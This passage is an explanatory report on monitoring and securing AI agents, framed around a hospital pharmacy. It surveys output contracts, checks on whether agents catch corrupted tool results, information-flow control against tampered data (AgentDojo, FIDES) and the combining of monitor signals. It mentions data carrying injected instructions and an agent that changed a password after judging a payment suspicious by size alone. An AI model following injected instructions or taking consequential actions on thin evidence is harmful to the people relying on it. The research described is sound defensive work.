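| Required field | In every example | The price list has no pack sizes |
| Repeated value | Matches the request in at least two examples | The agent asks about amoxicillin and gets ampicillin |
| Positive number | Above zero in at least three examples | A price of −£1.20 |
| Category | At least four examples with no more than eight different values | An order status that has never occurred before |
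| Linear relation | At least four examples, with three different values, that fit one line | A total that doesn't match the quantity |
| Order of dates | Correct in at least two examples | A delivery dated before its order |

The software also learns the type of each field. For the linear relation, it looks for constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that

$$y = \alpha x + \beta$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two fields of the same result. If amoxicillin has always cost £1.20 a pack, the software can learn from confirmations of amoxicillin orders that the total is 1.2 times the quantity. It will then flag an order for 360 packs with a total of £342. But it will also flag the first correct order after a price change, because it has learned a temporary pattern as if it were a rule.

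Panthi and Abdelfattah learned their contracts from 400 normal workflows in ToolMaze, a benchmark in which agents' tools fail. They divided the workflows into five groups and tested each group with contracts learned from the other four. The software built the five overlapping sets of contracts, with 15,041 rules in all, in under two seconds without a language model. On the harder workflows, the contracts flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of normal results. An earlier detector that used only a schema flagged 55% of the faults and 18% of the normal results.

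When a result breaks a contract, the monitor still passes it to the agent, but adds a note that describes the problem and lists tools the agent could use instead. Across four models, these notes raised the share of completed workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain seems to have come from the list of tools, because a warning without it worked no better than no warning. So in the pharmacy, a note about a suspicious stock figure should also direct the agent to the delivery records.

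The notes also have a downside. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, five workflows succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it.

### Faults the contracts miss

The faults in ToolMaze may happen to be the kind that such contracts detect. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore ran another test with eight types of fault based on Wu's incidents. Whoever designed these faults had not seen the contracts. The detection rate fell to 46.1% (35 of 76 faults) in runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and to 45.3% (34 of 75) with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

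The contracts caught 25 of the 30 faults (83%) that broke a rule about a structured value, such as a number or a category. They caught only 6 of the 27 faults (22%) inside plausible text, and none of the eight truncated results with either model. Truncated text is still text in the right field, so it breaks none of the learned rules. In the pharmacy, the contracts would probably flag a negative price but miss a supplier's note that gives the wrong storage temperature for insulin.

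About two thirds of the workflows with these faults finished successfully, with or without the monitor, but in some of the successful runs the agent had used corrupted values. When the researchers searched 122 runs without the monitor for distinctive corrupted values, they found 27 in which the agent had copied one into a later tool call or its final answer. Of those 27 runs, 17 still counted as successful. The true number of runs with copied values may be higher, because the search detected only exact copies of at least eight characters.

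This happens because a benchmark can test whether the agent completed the workflow without checking every value it passed on. The pharmacy's agent might order the correct 360 packs but copy the wrong batch number into the stock record. A check that the order arrived would pass, and the pharmacy might discover the mistake only when the manufacturer recalled that batch.

The 46% figure describes how one set of contracts handled planted faults from one source, so it isn't an estimate of what a hospital would catch. Wu's incidents all come from one system, and Wu selected only failures that got past the automated checks. Wu estimates that people reading the agent's output discovered roughly 70% of these failures. That share would presumably be lower if the sample included the faults that software caught immediately.

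The incidents also show that a check can fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 checks passed for months because a mistake in a field name kept them from running any code. Wu noticed only when a new check did not react to a deliberately planted fault. A later section covers this method of testing checks.

### Flags on ordinary responses

Panthi and Abdelfattah also measured how often the contracts raised flags when nobody had planted a fault. They used 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. For each tool, they learned contracts from 45 responses and tested them on others, and they repeated this five times. The contracts flagged 0.80% of the test responses, and all the flags came from 54 of the tools. At this rate, 600 tool calls a night by the pharmacy's agent would produce about five flags.

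The researchers didn't determine whether each flag was justified, so the figure is neither a failure rate nor a false alarm rate. Some flags clearly were justified, such as one for a flight-information tool that returned an error about an invalid airport code inside a response marked as successful. But 62% of the flags were for unexpected fields, which are often harmless. The collection also left out responses that the tools had marked as failures, and nobody knows how many faults the contracts missed in the remaining responses.

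### Whether agents catch what the checks miss

A wrong value that looks normal can pass all these checks, so the agent may be the last chance to catch it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested whether agents catch such values in 1,920 trials. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as booking travel, trading and managing files. The models were one standard and one reasoning version from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families.

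Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed parameter, or a corrupted result. The corruption changed a number by 20% to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field. Another model judged from the agent's words whether it had treated the result as a problem:

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Agent reached the expected end state |
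|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The 58.8% for corrupted results overstates how well the agents did, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If the agents would have raised the same share of complaints anyway, the proportion $d$ in which they noticed the corruption itself satisfies

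$$d + (1 - d) \times 0.268 = 0.588$$

which gives about 44%.

The last column compares each run with a separate fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Even two fault-free runs reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time, and a missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered this rate. As with the completed workflows in ToolMaze, corrupted values may still have done harm, because the measure covers changes to the simulated systems but not wrong figures that the agent only reported to the user.

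Reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions, though they were more likely to change their next action. Telling the agent to briefly check each result against what it expected had no measurable effect. The instruction that Sethi and colleagues tested worked much better, probably because the responses in their test were visibly unusable. An agent can't tell that a number is 30% too low unless it has something to compare it with.

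The study tested the checking instruction on only one pair of models, and its three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models. The tasks came from one benchmark, and the models are older than today's best. The judge agreed with a human in 86% of the trials that both coded. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

If the amoxicillin figure changes from 140 to 100 on its way to the agent, it falls by 29%, which is within the range that these agents often missed. An agent that misses the drop will order 400 packs instead of 360. The table will pass the schema check, the count by ward will be correct, and a positive whole number will not violate any learned contract. But the control total will be 40 packs short.

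## Checking that inputs are correctly classified

A drug register can be complete and up to date but still list morphine as an ordinary product. A schema check will accept the entry because "ordinary" is one of the values the column allows. To find this kind of error, the pharmacy has to compare each classification with the drug it describes.

### Three kinds of label

The pharmacy's records need labels for what a record is (such as a controlled or an ordinary drug), who may see it, and how far the hospital trusts its source. Each label can be too lax or too strict, and both mistakes do harm:

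| Label | Harm if it is too lax | Harm if it is too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | The register lists morphine as ordinary, so the agent orders it without a signature | The register lists paracetamol as controlled, so every order waits for a pharmacist |
| Confidentiality | A ward record carries the label "public", so the agent copies a patient's name into an order | The price list carries the label "confidential", so the agent can't quote a price back to the supplier |
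| Trust | An unverified email carries the label "trusted", so the agent counts on a delivery that never comes | A genuine delivery note carries the label "untrusted", so the agent ignores 400 packs and orders 360 more |

A label that is too strict can keep an agent from learning that something has changed. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that gives less weight to information from low-trust sources. When a true correction arrived through a low-trust channel, this memory led to the wrong answer, while a simpler memory without trust weighting led to the right one.

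Data can be correctly labeled as trusted and still be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that authentication establishes where data came from, not whether it is right. For example, the label "trusted" was correct for the outdated stock table because the table came from the hospital's own database.

### How labels combine

The agent often produces new data from several records, for example by multiplying a quantity by a price. The result needs labels of its own. The usual rule is that it takes the stricter confidentiality and the lower trust of its inputs. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply this rule to agents that keep information from one request to the next. With ordered levels, it is

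$$(c_1, t_1) \sqcup (c_2, t_2) = (\max(c_1, c_2),\ \min(t_1, t_2))$$

Here $c$ is the level of confidentiality, $t$ is the level of trust, and $\sqcup$ means "combined with". Suppose the pharmacy uses three levels of confidentiality (public, internal and confidential) and two of trust (untrusted and trusted). Two combinations then look like this:

| Data | Confidentiality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ward record: a named patient takes two packs of a cancer medicine a month | Confidential | Trusted |
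| Price list: the medicine costs £900 a pack | Public | Trusted |
| **Result: the patient's treatment costs £1,800 a month** | **Confidential** | **Trusted** |
| Stock table: 140 packs of amoxicillin | Internal | Trusted |
| Unverified supplier email: 200 more packs will arrive tomorrow | Public | Untrusted |
| **Result: the agent should order 160 packs** | **Internal** | **Untrusted** |

The cost of the treatment has to be confidential because anyone who knows the public price can divide £1,800 by £900 and work out how much the patient takes. The order for 160 packs comes from 500 − 140 − 200, and the 200 comes from the email. If the email is wrong, the order will be 200 packs too small even if the stock table is accurate, so the result is no more reliable than the email.

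A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers instead of giving a level. Only people on every input's list may then read the result. For example, suppose ward 7's nurses and the pharmacists may read a ward record, and the pharmacists and the finance office may read a supplier's contract. Only the pharmacists may read a report that draws on both.

No equally general rule determines a record's kind. An order for morphine and amoxicillin needs a signature because morphine requires one, but a table of the two drugs' average prices doesn't.

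### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, keeps them attached as the data moves, and checks them before each action. Computer scientists developed it decades ago for ordinary programs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

Their software labels data when a tool returns it. A label can cover a whole response or a single field, so an email's date can be labeled trusted and its text untrusted. The software also keeps a label for the model's context, which is everything the model has read so far. Because the software can't tell which parts of the context shaped a given output, it gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

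Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy for that tool, so the same labels always get the same answer. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if the decision and all the values in the request come from trusted data.
- The agent may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is among its permitted readers.

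The drawback is that a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model with no tools answer a question about it. The policy may accept an answer from untrusted data if the answer can only be "yes" or "no", because the data then has very little influence on what happens next. For example, the pharmacy could ask whether an email announces a delivery of amoxicillin, though a "yes" would still be misleading if the email were wrong.

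The method guarantees that data doesn't flow directly to places the policy forbids, but it doesn't limit what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent asks a supplier about a rare medicine only when a ward record shows that a patient needs it. The supplier never receives the record but can infer from the question that there is such a patient. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would prevent this, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

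They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody had tampered with the data:

| Setting | Basic agent, no label checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
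| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent, and the lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The basic agent did better on travel because the policies let many travel tools work with untrusted data. In further runs with tampered data, the researchers counted 152 harmful outcomes for the basic agent without checks and none for any agent with checks.

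Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. In the pharmacy, the same policy would stop the agent from acting on a ward's emailed request for more insulin until someone had verified the email.

Hiding data can also lead the agent to make decisions with too little information. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted descriptions of the transactions. The agent never looked at them, judged a payment suspicious by its size alone, and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success, but an overseer might well want the agent to read the description first.

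The evaluation doesn't show what happens when labels are wrong. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's tests tampered with it. The labels therefore matched the tests exactly. A hospital doesn't know in advance which fields will turn out to be unreliable.

### Labels that only get stricter

Combining labels can make them stricter but never more lax. Restrictive labels therefore spread until they block useful work, which *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls label creep. Suppose the pharmacy's agent reads an unverified email about amoxicillin at the start of the night. Everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, so all 150 orders have to wait for a pharmacist, including those for other medicines.

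More precise tracking would solve this, but *Kairos* (2026) describes following individual values through a language model as an open problem. In the meantime, checking labels can stop agents from completing many tasks. Girrens and Wang's system writes a complete plan and checks its labels before any tool runs. On AgentDojo, the checks rejected about 53% of plans, usually because an action relied on untrusted data, and lowered the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. These results come from a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, which often failed the tasks even without the checks.

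Confidentiality labels also spread to data derived from confidential sources. The usual order for 360 packs of amoxicillin is based partly on the internal stock table, so the quantity is labelled internal too, and a strict policy would forbid the agent from sending it to the supplier. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send data out if either the recipients may read it or the decision to send it rests only on trusted data. The order meets the second condition, but that condition relies on the agent to send only what it should. Even with trusted data, the agent could copy a patient's name into the order's comment field by mistake.

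One of several proposed ways to limit label creep is to divide the work so that only some agents read sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues simulated this without a language model, using random tasks of 20 tool calls, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when everything passed through a central coordinator than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly.

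Using more agents lowered the share but created more links to monitor. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Assigning sensitive calls to particular agents also helped, but no arrangement completely prevented label creep. The simulation measured how far labels spread, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

Another approach is to read untrusted data in a temporary branch of the agent's session. In the system described in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the branch takes on the stricter label and can return only an answer that fits a fixed form, while the main session keeps its old label. For example, the branch could read the supplier's email and return "delivery announced" or "no delivery announced". Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a branch can return a permitted answer that is false, so somebody still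 has to decide whether to trust the answer. They report that their system maintained 64.2% to 91% utility in tests on two benchmarks.

*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in an agent's memory separately instead of giving the whole session one label. A note based on the amoxicillin email would then be untrusted, while a note about insulin from the stock table would stay trusted. The software has to identify each note's sources correctly. If it overlooks the email, it gives the amoxicillin note a label that is too lax, a mistake that a single label for the whole session would have avoided.

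The system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to detect influence even when the agent has rephrased the data. On its developers' own benchmark, it found 93.5% of the real flows from a source to an action, compared with 54.0% for FIDES. The flows it missed were mostly ones where the agent had changed the wording or carried information from one session to another. A pharmacy that relied on it would have fewer orders on hold, but some orders based on unverified emails would go through as trusted.

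Kolluri and colleagues instead ask a person to endorse the data, which means changing its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, but a careless endorsement could also let through ten wrong actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, their system needed an average of 19.2 interventions over the whole AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES completed 75.7%. They counted interventions only in successful runs. They also assumed that a person would approve each one, so the result doesn't show whether people endorse the right data.

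Endorsing data shouldn't make it less confidential. If a pharmacist confirms that a ward record is accurate, the record is still private. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, an endorsement can raise the trust of a value but can't lower its confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar one-off permission to release confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. They have a person approve each release instead.

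The pharmacy can avoid much of the problem because little of the calculation needs a language model. Ordinary code can subtract the stock from the target and give the result only the labels of those two figures, regardless of what else the agent has read. Emails can go to a separate branch, and a pharmacist can endorse the few that would change an order.

### Estimating label errors by sampling

All these systems depend on the labels the data has when it enters. Costa and colleagues assume the labels are already attached or that software can infer them. *Kairos* takes them from a policy that somebody has to write in advance. Girrens and Wang note that a wrong policy can block safe work or allow unsafe work, and leave it to future research to measure how much misclassification their system can tolerate.

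The pharmacy can at least estimate how many of its own labels are wrong. Suppose the drug register takes its labels from a regional catalogue of 20,000 products. A pharmacist draws 300 of them at random, classifies each one from its ingredients and strength, and compares the result with the catalogue. The pharmacist shouldn't see the catalogue's label before classifying a product, because it is easy to agree with an existing answer.

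Suppose all 300 labels are right. If a share $p$ of all the labels in the catalogue were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without an error would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The error rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 200 wrong labels among the 20,000. The audit can't rule out that many errors, but it doesn't show that they exist. For a sample without errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate.

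If the pharmacist finds one error, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or more than 300 labels. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the pharmacist would have to check about 3,000 records and find no errors. At a minute each, that would take 50 hours instead of five.

The sample has to be random, rather than the 300 products the hospital orders most often, because staff have probably already noticed and corrected the errors in those. The result applies only to the edition of the catalogue that the pharmacist sampled, so the audit needs to be repeated after a large update.

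The same arithmetic works for the other kinds of label. To check confidentiality labels, the auditor can compare each record's label with the hospital's rules on who may see the record's contents. To check trust labels, the auditor can confirm whether the source met the hospital's conditions, such as having a verified sender.

### Rare and serious categories

An overall error rate counts every wrong label equally, but labelling morphine as ordinary is much worse than labelling paracetamol as controlled. Suppose 100 of the catalogue's 20,000 products are controlled drugs. A random sample of 300 products will include one or two of them on average, and about 22% of such samples will include none.

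Now suppose the catalogue lists ten of the 100 controlled drugs as ordinary. That is only 0.05% of all the labels, but 10% of the controlled drugs. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of the ten is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{300}{20{,}000}\right)^{10} = 0.985^{10} \approx 0.86$$

So 86% of such audits would miss this problem, and an audit that found no other errors would report an upper bound of 1%. That bound would be correct for the catalogue as a whole, but it would give almost no information about the labels the pharmacy most needs to get right.

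Controlled drugs therefore need a separate check. The pharmacist can't just check the products labelled "controlled", because the ten mislabelled drugs aren't among them. That would only reveal ordinary drugs wrongly labelled as controlled. Instead, the pharmacist should use an independent source, such as the government's list of controlled substances, to find every product in the catalogue that contains one. There are only 100 such products, so the pharmacist can check them all in less than two hours rather than take a sample.

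Some serious categories are too large for this, or have no official list. For example, ward records that identify a patient indirectly, such as through a rare disease, are hard to list in advance. The pharmacy can take a separate random sample from the places most likely to have such records, such as wards that treat rare diseases, and a smaller one from everywhere else. It should report the two error rates separately, because an average could hide the more serious one.

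### When the rule reads the wrong label too

Suppose the pharmacy has a rule that holds any order for more than 20 packs of a controlled drug. The register wrongly lists morphine as ordinary, so the agent orders 60 packs without asking for a signature. The rule doesn't hold the order, because it uses the same register to identify controlled drugs. If the order costs less than £5,000, the spending limit won't stop it either.

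This is a shared failure, in which one fault misleads both the agent and a check on it. The log will show that the agent followed the signature requirement and that the order passed the rule for controlled drugs. A pharmacist might see these as two separate reasons to trust the order, but both depend on the same entry in the register, so together they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Information-flow control wouldn't help here because the register is a trusted source that the agent is allowed to use, so the order satisfies the policy. Lowering the quantity limit wouldn't help either, because the rule never reaches the quantity check.

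The rule needs a source other than the register to determine what the drug is. It can match the product's active ingredient against the government's list of controlled drugs and hold the order if the list and the register disagree. As with any second source, this works only if the list wasn't compiled from the register. A language model that reads the trace might also detect the error, since its training data probably identified morphine as a controlled drug. The pharmacy should then instruct the model to check whether the register's label is correct.

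A missing label, like the blank signature column described earlier, can cause the same failure. Kravchenko and colleagues' system records missing confidentiality and trust labels as "unknown". The data can still pass through intermediate steps, but any check that needs the missing label fails until an approved procedure supplies one. The pharmacy can treat a missing drug kind the same way.

The pharmacy can also count how often the rule matches an order for a controlled drug. If the hospital uses morphine every week but the rule hasn't matched a morphine order in a month, the label is probably wrong. This check is easy, but it works only for drugs the hospital orders regularly. A month without a match would be normal for a drug it buys once a year, so the pharmacy could catch that mistake before the order went out only by comparing the label with the official list.

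## Combining the signals into an estimate of reliability

For each order, the pharmacist may have a flag from the action monitor, a flag from an input check, both or neither. No combination proves the order right or wrong. To judge how reliable an order is from these signals, the pharmacist needs to know how often past orders with the same combination were wrong.

### A case of 10,000 orders

Suppose the pharmacy audits 10,000 past orders. (All the figures in this case are invented.) An order counts as wrong if a pharmacist who knew the true stock, prices and drug types would have changed it. The inputs were defective for 1,000 orders, but many defects did no harm, such as an outdated price from a supplier that was still the cheapest. Only 20% of these orders were wrong. With sound inputs, 1% were wrong:

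| Inputs | Wrong orders | Right orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Defective | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The action monitor flags 70% of the wrong orders on sound inputs, but only 10% of the wrong orders on defective inputs, because most of those orders follow correctly from the data the agent read. It also flags 2% of right orders. The input check flags 80% of defective inputs and 5% of sound ones. Among sound inputs, and likewise among defective ones, the input check's result doesn't change the chance that the order is wrong or that the action monitor flags it.

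An order that only the input check flags has a 12% chance of being wrong. On sound inputs, the action monitor misses 27 of the 90 wrong orders, and the input check flags 5% of those, or about 1. On defective inputs, the action monitor misses 180 of the 200 wrong orders, and the input check flags 80% of those, or 144. The same calculation for right orders gives 1,064, so about 145 of the 1,209 orders that only the input check flags are wrong.

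In general, for a result $a$ from the action monitor and a result $i$ from the input check,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid a, i) = \frac{\sum_s N_s\, P(\text{wrong} \mid s)\, P(a \mid \text{wrong}, s)\, P(i \mid s)}{\sum_s N_s\, P(a \mid s)\, P(i \mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the state of the input (sound or defective) and $N_s$ is the number of orders in that state. The four possible combinations are:

| Signals | Orders | Wrong orders | Chance that an order is wrong |
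|---|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | 8,514 | 62 | 0.7% |
| Only the input check flags | 1,209 | 145 | 12% |
| Only the action monitor flags | 236 | 64 | 27% |
| Both flag | 41 | 19 | 47% |

Without any signals, the chance that an order is wrong is 290 in 10,000, or 2.9%. If the pharmacy has only an action monitor and it raises no alarm, the chance is 2.1%, hardly an improvement. Of the 207 wrong orders that the monitor misses, 180 come from defective inputs. If an input check also raises no alarm, the chance falls to 0.7%.

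Half of the wrong orders are in the second row, where the action monitor found nothing. But most orders in that row are right, so an input flag is a reason to check the order, not to assume it is wrong.

These percentages also depend on how common defects are. If the stock database has more errors one month and 3,000 of the 10,000 orders have defective inputs, an order that neither check flags has a 1.8% chance of being wrong, even though both checks work as well as before.

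### When the signals depend on each other

A common shortcut is to look up each signal's record separately and multiply. The prior odds of a wrong order are 290 to 9,710, or about 0.030. The action monitor flags 28.6% of all wrong orders and 2% of right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 14.3. The input check flags 56.7% of wrong orders and 11.2% of right ones, which multiplies them by 5.07. If both flag, this gives

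$$0.030 \times 14.3 \times 5.07 \approx 2.17$$

Odds of 2.17 to 1 are a probability of 68%, but the true figure is 47%.

The two checks mostly catch different wrong orders, because the action monitor does best on sound inputs, where the input check rarely flags anything. The shortcut assumes that among wrong orders, a flag from one check is equally likely whether or not the other has flagged. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives an estimate of 47 wrong orders, out of 290, that both checks flag. The actual number is 19.

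Dependence is more dangerous when it comes from a shared failure. Suppose the input check compares the stock table with a report from the same database, and so flags only 20% of defective inputs instead of 80%. Of the 9,092 orders that neither signal flags, 170 are then wrong, or 1.9%. The rate with the action monitor alone would be 2.1%, so the input check is almost useless. A pharmacist who relied on the old figure of 0.7% would underestimate the risk by more than half.

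The failure would also be easy to mistake for an improvement in the data, because the input check now flags 650 of the 10,000 orders, down from 1,250.

### Rules for combining signals

The simplest rule is to block an order if any check fails. In the invented case, it stops 228 of the 290 wrong orders, but also 1,258 right ones, which somebody then has to review. The rule makes sense for checks that almost never raise a false alarm, such as one for a missing signature on a morphine order. It works badly with many slightly unreliable checks. If ten independent checks each flag 2% of right orders, about 18% of right orders will fail at least one.

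Another rule is to use the worse of the two signals. The pharmacy works out how often orders are wrong for each result of each check, ignoring the other check, and uses the higher of the two rates that apply to an order. Orders are wrong 30% of the time when the action monitor raises a flag and 2.1% of the time when it doesn't. For the input check, the figures are 13% and 1.4%.

A weighted score adds points for each signal and converts the total into a probability. If the points come from each signal's separate record, this is the same calculation as the shortcut above, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. Here is how these two rules compare with the rates the pharmacy measured for each combination:

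| Signals | Measured rate | Weighted score | Worst signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | 0.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Only the input check flags | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Only the action monitor flags | 27% | 17% | 30% |
| Both flag | 47% | 68% | 30% |

Using only the worst signal gives a cautious estimate in the first three rows, but the estimate is too low in the last row because it ignores the second flag. The weighted score ranks the four combinations correctly, which is enough to decide what to look at first, but its percentages are unreliable.

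Better weights would help only partly. An action flag multiplies the odds of a wrong order by about 51 when the input check has not flagged, but by about 6.5 when it has. No single weight for the action flag can be right in both situations, so the score needs an extra term for cases where both checks flag.

Measuring the failure rate for each combination avoids this problem but takes a lot of data. At 150 orders a night, the pharmacy needs about 67 nights to collect 10,000 orders, and both checks will have flagged only 41 of them. If 19 of those are wrong, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 62%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because one outdated stock table can affect dozens of orders on the same night, so the orders aren't independent. With ten checks instead of two, there would be 1,024 combinations, and most would have no orders.

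### When a check did not run

Suppose the action monitor raises no flag, but the input check times out before examining the stock table. There is then only one signal, and the estimated chance of a wrong order should be 2.1%. If the software records the timeout as "no flag", the pharmacist will see two quiet signals and estimate only 0.7%. Recording it as a flag would raise the estimate to 12%, which is too high.

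The log therefore needs to record each check as passed, flagged or unknown. When a result is unknown, the pharmacist has to use the failure rate for the available signals.

That rate is right only if the timeout is unrelated to data quality. Suppose the check fails to run on 2% of sound inputs but 30% of defective ones, because the same database fault causes both the timeouts and the defects. An order with no alert from the action monitor and no result from the input check then has a 12% chance of being wrong, about the same as if the input check had flagged it. The pharmacy can check for this by measuring the failure rate for "unknown" separately.

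*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between uncertainty and failure probability. It defines certainty as the lowest probability of being correct that the available evidence can justify, so 100% uncertainty means that nobody knows whether the output is faulty, while a 100% failure probability means that it definitely is. A pharmacy with no working checks and no record of past orders would have 100% uncertainty.

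Groß and colleagues also describe how software can respond to high uncertainty. Their example is a vehicle that keeps a safe distance from the one in front and uses a model to estimate how well the leading vehicle can grip the road. If the estimate is too uncertain, the software replaces it with the worst case, and the vehicle leaves a bigger gap. The acceptable level of uncertainty can vary with the situation, since a collision at low speed does less harm.

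The pharmacy could have a safe default too, but the worst case isn't obvious. If the agent orders too much amoxicillin, some of it may expire, and if it orders too little, patients may go without. A reasonable default might be to order a few days' supply until somebody has counted the stock.

### Uncertainty wrappers, 2019 to 2023

Before language-model agents were common, researchers worked on a similar problem in image recognition. A model that reads traffic signs may have a low average error rate, but it makes more errors in fog or with a dirty lens. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed software that surrounds such a model and attaches an uncertainty estimate to each answer, without needing access to the model's internals.

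*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how to use a decision tree to estimate how likely a model is to be wrong. Engineers first choose factors that could affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness and distance, and decide how to measure each one. They then train the tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, to divide past cases into groups, called leaves, with similar error rates. Finally, they use separate data to measure how often the model was wrong in each leaf, and raise that rate to an upper bound at a chosen level of confidence.

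A decision tree deals with the problem of too many combinations by using only the checks that separate good cases from bad ones. The pharmacy's tree might first split orders by whether the stock figure is more than ten hours old. It might then split those with older figures by whether a delivery has arrived since, and those with newer figures by whether the action monitor flagged the order. The pharmacy would then need a failure rate for each of the tree's four leaves rather than for every possible combination of checks.

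The upper bound matters most for small leaves. For a leaf with 200 past cases and no errors, the calculation used earlier for the drug catalogue gives a bound of about 3.4% at 99.9% confidence, so the wrapper's estimate of the error rate is never zero just because no error has happened yet.

#### The scope check and the combined estimate

A decision tree can't give a reliable rate for situations that its data didn't include, so a second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the model is operating outside its intended scope. For a model tested only on German roads, this part can check the car's GPS position or measure how much recent images differ from those used in development.

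Let $u_1$ be the chance of a wrong answer within the scope, and $u_2$ the chance that the case is outside it. Kläs and Sembach assume that answers outside the scope are never correct, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that lies outside. An answer can then be correct only if the case is within the scope, which has a probability of $1 - u_2$, and the model also gets it right, which has a probability of $1 - u_1$. The combined uncertainty is

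$$u = 1 - (1 - u_1)(1 - u_2)$$

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) writes the same formula as $u_1(1 - u_2) + u_2$ and uses it as an upper bound on the chance of a safety failure.

If an order has a 0.7% chance of being wrong under normal conditions, and there is a 2% chance that conditions are outside anything the pharmacy has measured, the formula gives 1 − 0.993 × 0.98, or 2.7%. Most of that comes from the scope check, which is appropriate when the agent may be dealing with a new supplier or an epidemic.

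Multiplying is correct here because $u_1$ already assumes that the case is within scope. The same formula would be wrong for the action monitor and the input check. Their separate rates when quiet are 2.1% and 1.4%, which the formula would combine into 3.5%. An order with two reassuring signals would then look riskier than one with no signals at all.

#### How well the wrappers worked

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, studied a model that identifies a traffic sign in each of several pictures taken as a car approaches it. Taking the majority answer so far reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% over series of ten images. The researchers then compared several ways of combining uncertainties to estimate how uncertain that answer was.

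In the table below, a lower Brier score is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate.

| Estimate for the majority answer | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the uncertainties so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
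| Decision tree that also uses the history of the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The model's mistakes on successive images tend to occur together, because the same fog or dirty lens affects every image in the series. Multiplying the uncertainties treats the mistakes as independent, so two images with 10% uncertainty each give a product of only 1%, which is too low. The product's Brier score was slightly better than that of the latest image alone, so the researchers would have missed the problem if they had looked only at that score.

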